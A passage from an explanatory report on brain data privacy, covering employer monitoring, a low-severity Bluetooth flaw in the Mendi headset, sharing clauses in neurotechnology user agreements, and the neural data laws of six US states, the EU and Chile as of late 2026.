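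Brain data can reveal health information more easily than a person's name. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy and study sleep disorders, so an expert may recognise signs of illness without a decoder. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that analysts can also use brain data to detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that an employer could use the results to discriminate. Some employers already monitor brain signals for fatigue. Hitachi's SmartCap headbands track alertness in trucking and mining, and a Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home after warnings from sensors in their hats.

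Inferences from stolen brain data can harm people even when they are wrong. Suppose 5% of a workforce has depression and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of people with it and 80% of people without it. Among 1,000 workers, it would flag 40 of the 50 who are depressed and 190 of the 950 who are not. Only about 17% of those flagged would be depressed, but an employer might act on the result anyway.

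### How recordings could get out

One way to steal brain data is to intercept an unencrypted wireless link, such as the Mendi headset's. The headset shines near-infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. GCVE's *Mendi Neurofeedback Headset Bluetooth Low Energy cleartext transmission* (2026), an entry in a flaw catalogue, dates the flaw's disclosure to 7 March 2026 and lists no known exploitation.

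The flaw scored 3.1 out of 10, which counts as low. The score uses the same formula that gave the Flow headset 8.1. Here the loss of confidentiality is low (C = 0.22), nothing else is affected, and the attack is difficult (K = 0.44 instead of 0.77). This makes the impact 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41, and the ease of attack 1.62. The difficulty is debatable. The original submission, *Mendi Innovation AB Mendi V4 Cleartext Transmission of Sensitive Information* (drewbug, 2026), reports that anyone within Bluetooth range could listen with widely available equipment, without connecting to the headset or leaving a trace. With an easy attack, the score would be 4.3. If the loss of brain data also counted as high, it would be 6.5.

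The low rating for confidentiality seems reasonable for this device. Blood oxygen responds to brain activity over seconds, much too slowly to show a P300 response, and the signal comes from a small area behind the forehead. An eavesdropper could watch activity there rise and fall, but would struggle to work out what the person was thinking about.

A company's cloud storage would be a more valuable target than a single user's device, since it may hold months of recordings from thousands of users along with their names. An attacker would not need to be near those users, and could get the recordings if the company left a database unprotected, as DeepSeek did.

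Companies can also pass recordings on legally. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined the user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. According to the Neurorights Foundation (2024), which published the review, 29 of the companies took ownership of all the neural data their devices collected, with no apparent limit on access to it. Twenty reserved the right to share the data with others or sell it. The foundation campaigns for stricter laws, and the agreements show what companies are allowed to do with the data, which may be more than they actually do. But each company that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from.

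Neither the Mendi flaw nor these agreements count as theft of brain recordings. A breach at an ordinary health app would count only if someone took brain recordings from it.

### What the law protects in late 2026

At least six US states now give neural data special protection. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* describes the first of these laws, Colorado's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) compare it with later laws in California, Montana and Connecticut. The best guides to the two newest laws are Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) for Vermont and National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates* (2026) for Delaware.

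| State | Timing | Main protection | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive | Applies only to data used, or meant to be used, for identification |
| California | Passed in 2024 | People can have their data deleted or limit its sharing | Excludes inferences from non-neural data |
| Montana | Passed in 2025 | Detailed rules on express consent | Excludes physical effects of neural activity |
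| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | No sale or targeted advertising without consent | Covers only the central nervous system |
| Delaware | From January 2027 | Consent, and use only as necessary for the stated purpose | Many financial and healthcare organisations are exempt |
| Vermont | From January 2028 | The same, with separate consent for any sale | Covers only the central nervous system |

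The definitions determine which data the laws protect. Meta has tested a wristband that lets people control devices with nerve signals from the wrist. Those signals come from the peripheral nervous system, so Connecticut's and Vermont's definitions would leave them out. Colorado's law covers the peripheral nervous system, but it might not apply to a company that uses the signals only to guess someone's mood.

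Vermont's law would restrict the sharing that the Neurorights Foundation found. A user's consent to a meditation app collecting recordings would not by itself let the company use them for unrelated advertising. Cooley considers it unclear whether the company could train its own models on the recordings to improve the same app. The law applies to any company that handles the neural data of at least 3,000 consumers, whatever its revenue, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A second Vermont law recognises a right to mental privacy but places no duties on companies.

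Starting in January 2027, California will also bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). An exception for safety would probably allow headbands that detect when a driver is tired. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which may not deter a large employer.

No federal law gives consumers the rights over neural data that they have in Vermont or Delaware. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers recordings made in medical care but not most consumer devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Members of Congress have introduced bills on neural data, but none has passed. One of them, the MIND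 Act of 2025, would direct the FTC to study what protections are needed, so passing it would not immediately create those rights nationally.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention neural data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person and has stricter rules for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone. The stricter rules clearly cover an EEG that shows epilepsy, while they might not cover a concentration score from a game. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. CalMatters describes it as part of the first global standards on neural data, but governments do not have to follow it. Chile went further and gave brain privacy constitutional protection in 2021. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete a user's data, as tportal's *Sve popularniji uređaji koji prikupljaju neuronske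 podatke* reports.

### Does neural data need its own rules?

Supporters of separate rules argue that people cannot choose what a brain sensor picks up the way they choose what to type. The inner-speech study partly supports this, because a decoder trained on attempted speech also responded to imagined speech. Users also cannot easily judge what they are agreeing to if the same recording may reveal more in five years. Most consumer devices fall outside US medical privacy law, so without a specific rule, a company's user agreement may determine what happens to the data.

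The opposing argument is that general privacy law already covers these recordings. Tech Policy Press notes that many existing requirements will apply to any personal data from consumer neurotechnology, but asks whether they are enough. The Council of Europe calls its data protection convention a robust foundation but still wants human rights frameworks re-evaluated in light of neural data.

Laws that give brain data special protection also have to define which data they cover. TechNet, which represents companies including Meta, Apple and Amazon, tried to limit California's law to data from the central nervous system. Josh Becker, the senator behind the law, replied that signals from the wrist can also reveal mental states. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who worked on UNESCO's framework, thinks the final law is still too narrow because it leaves out eye tracking and similar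 signals. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that some newer bills include information inferred from behaviour and others exclude it.

Farahany's point is strong. A worker who loses a job because software labelled them depressed is no better off if the software watched their eyes instead of their brain. Delaware's new law partly addresses this by treating an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal a sensitive characteristic, whatever data it came from. Rules about inferences could therefore provide much of the protection that supporters want from neural data laws. They would do less to protect raw recordings from which nobody has yet inferred anything. A specific rule limiting collection and storage makes more sense for those, because companies would then hold fewer recordings that could be stolen.
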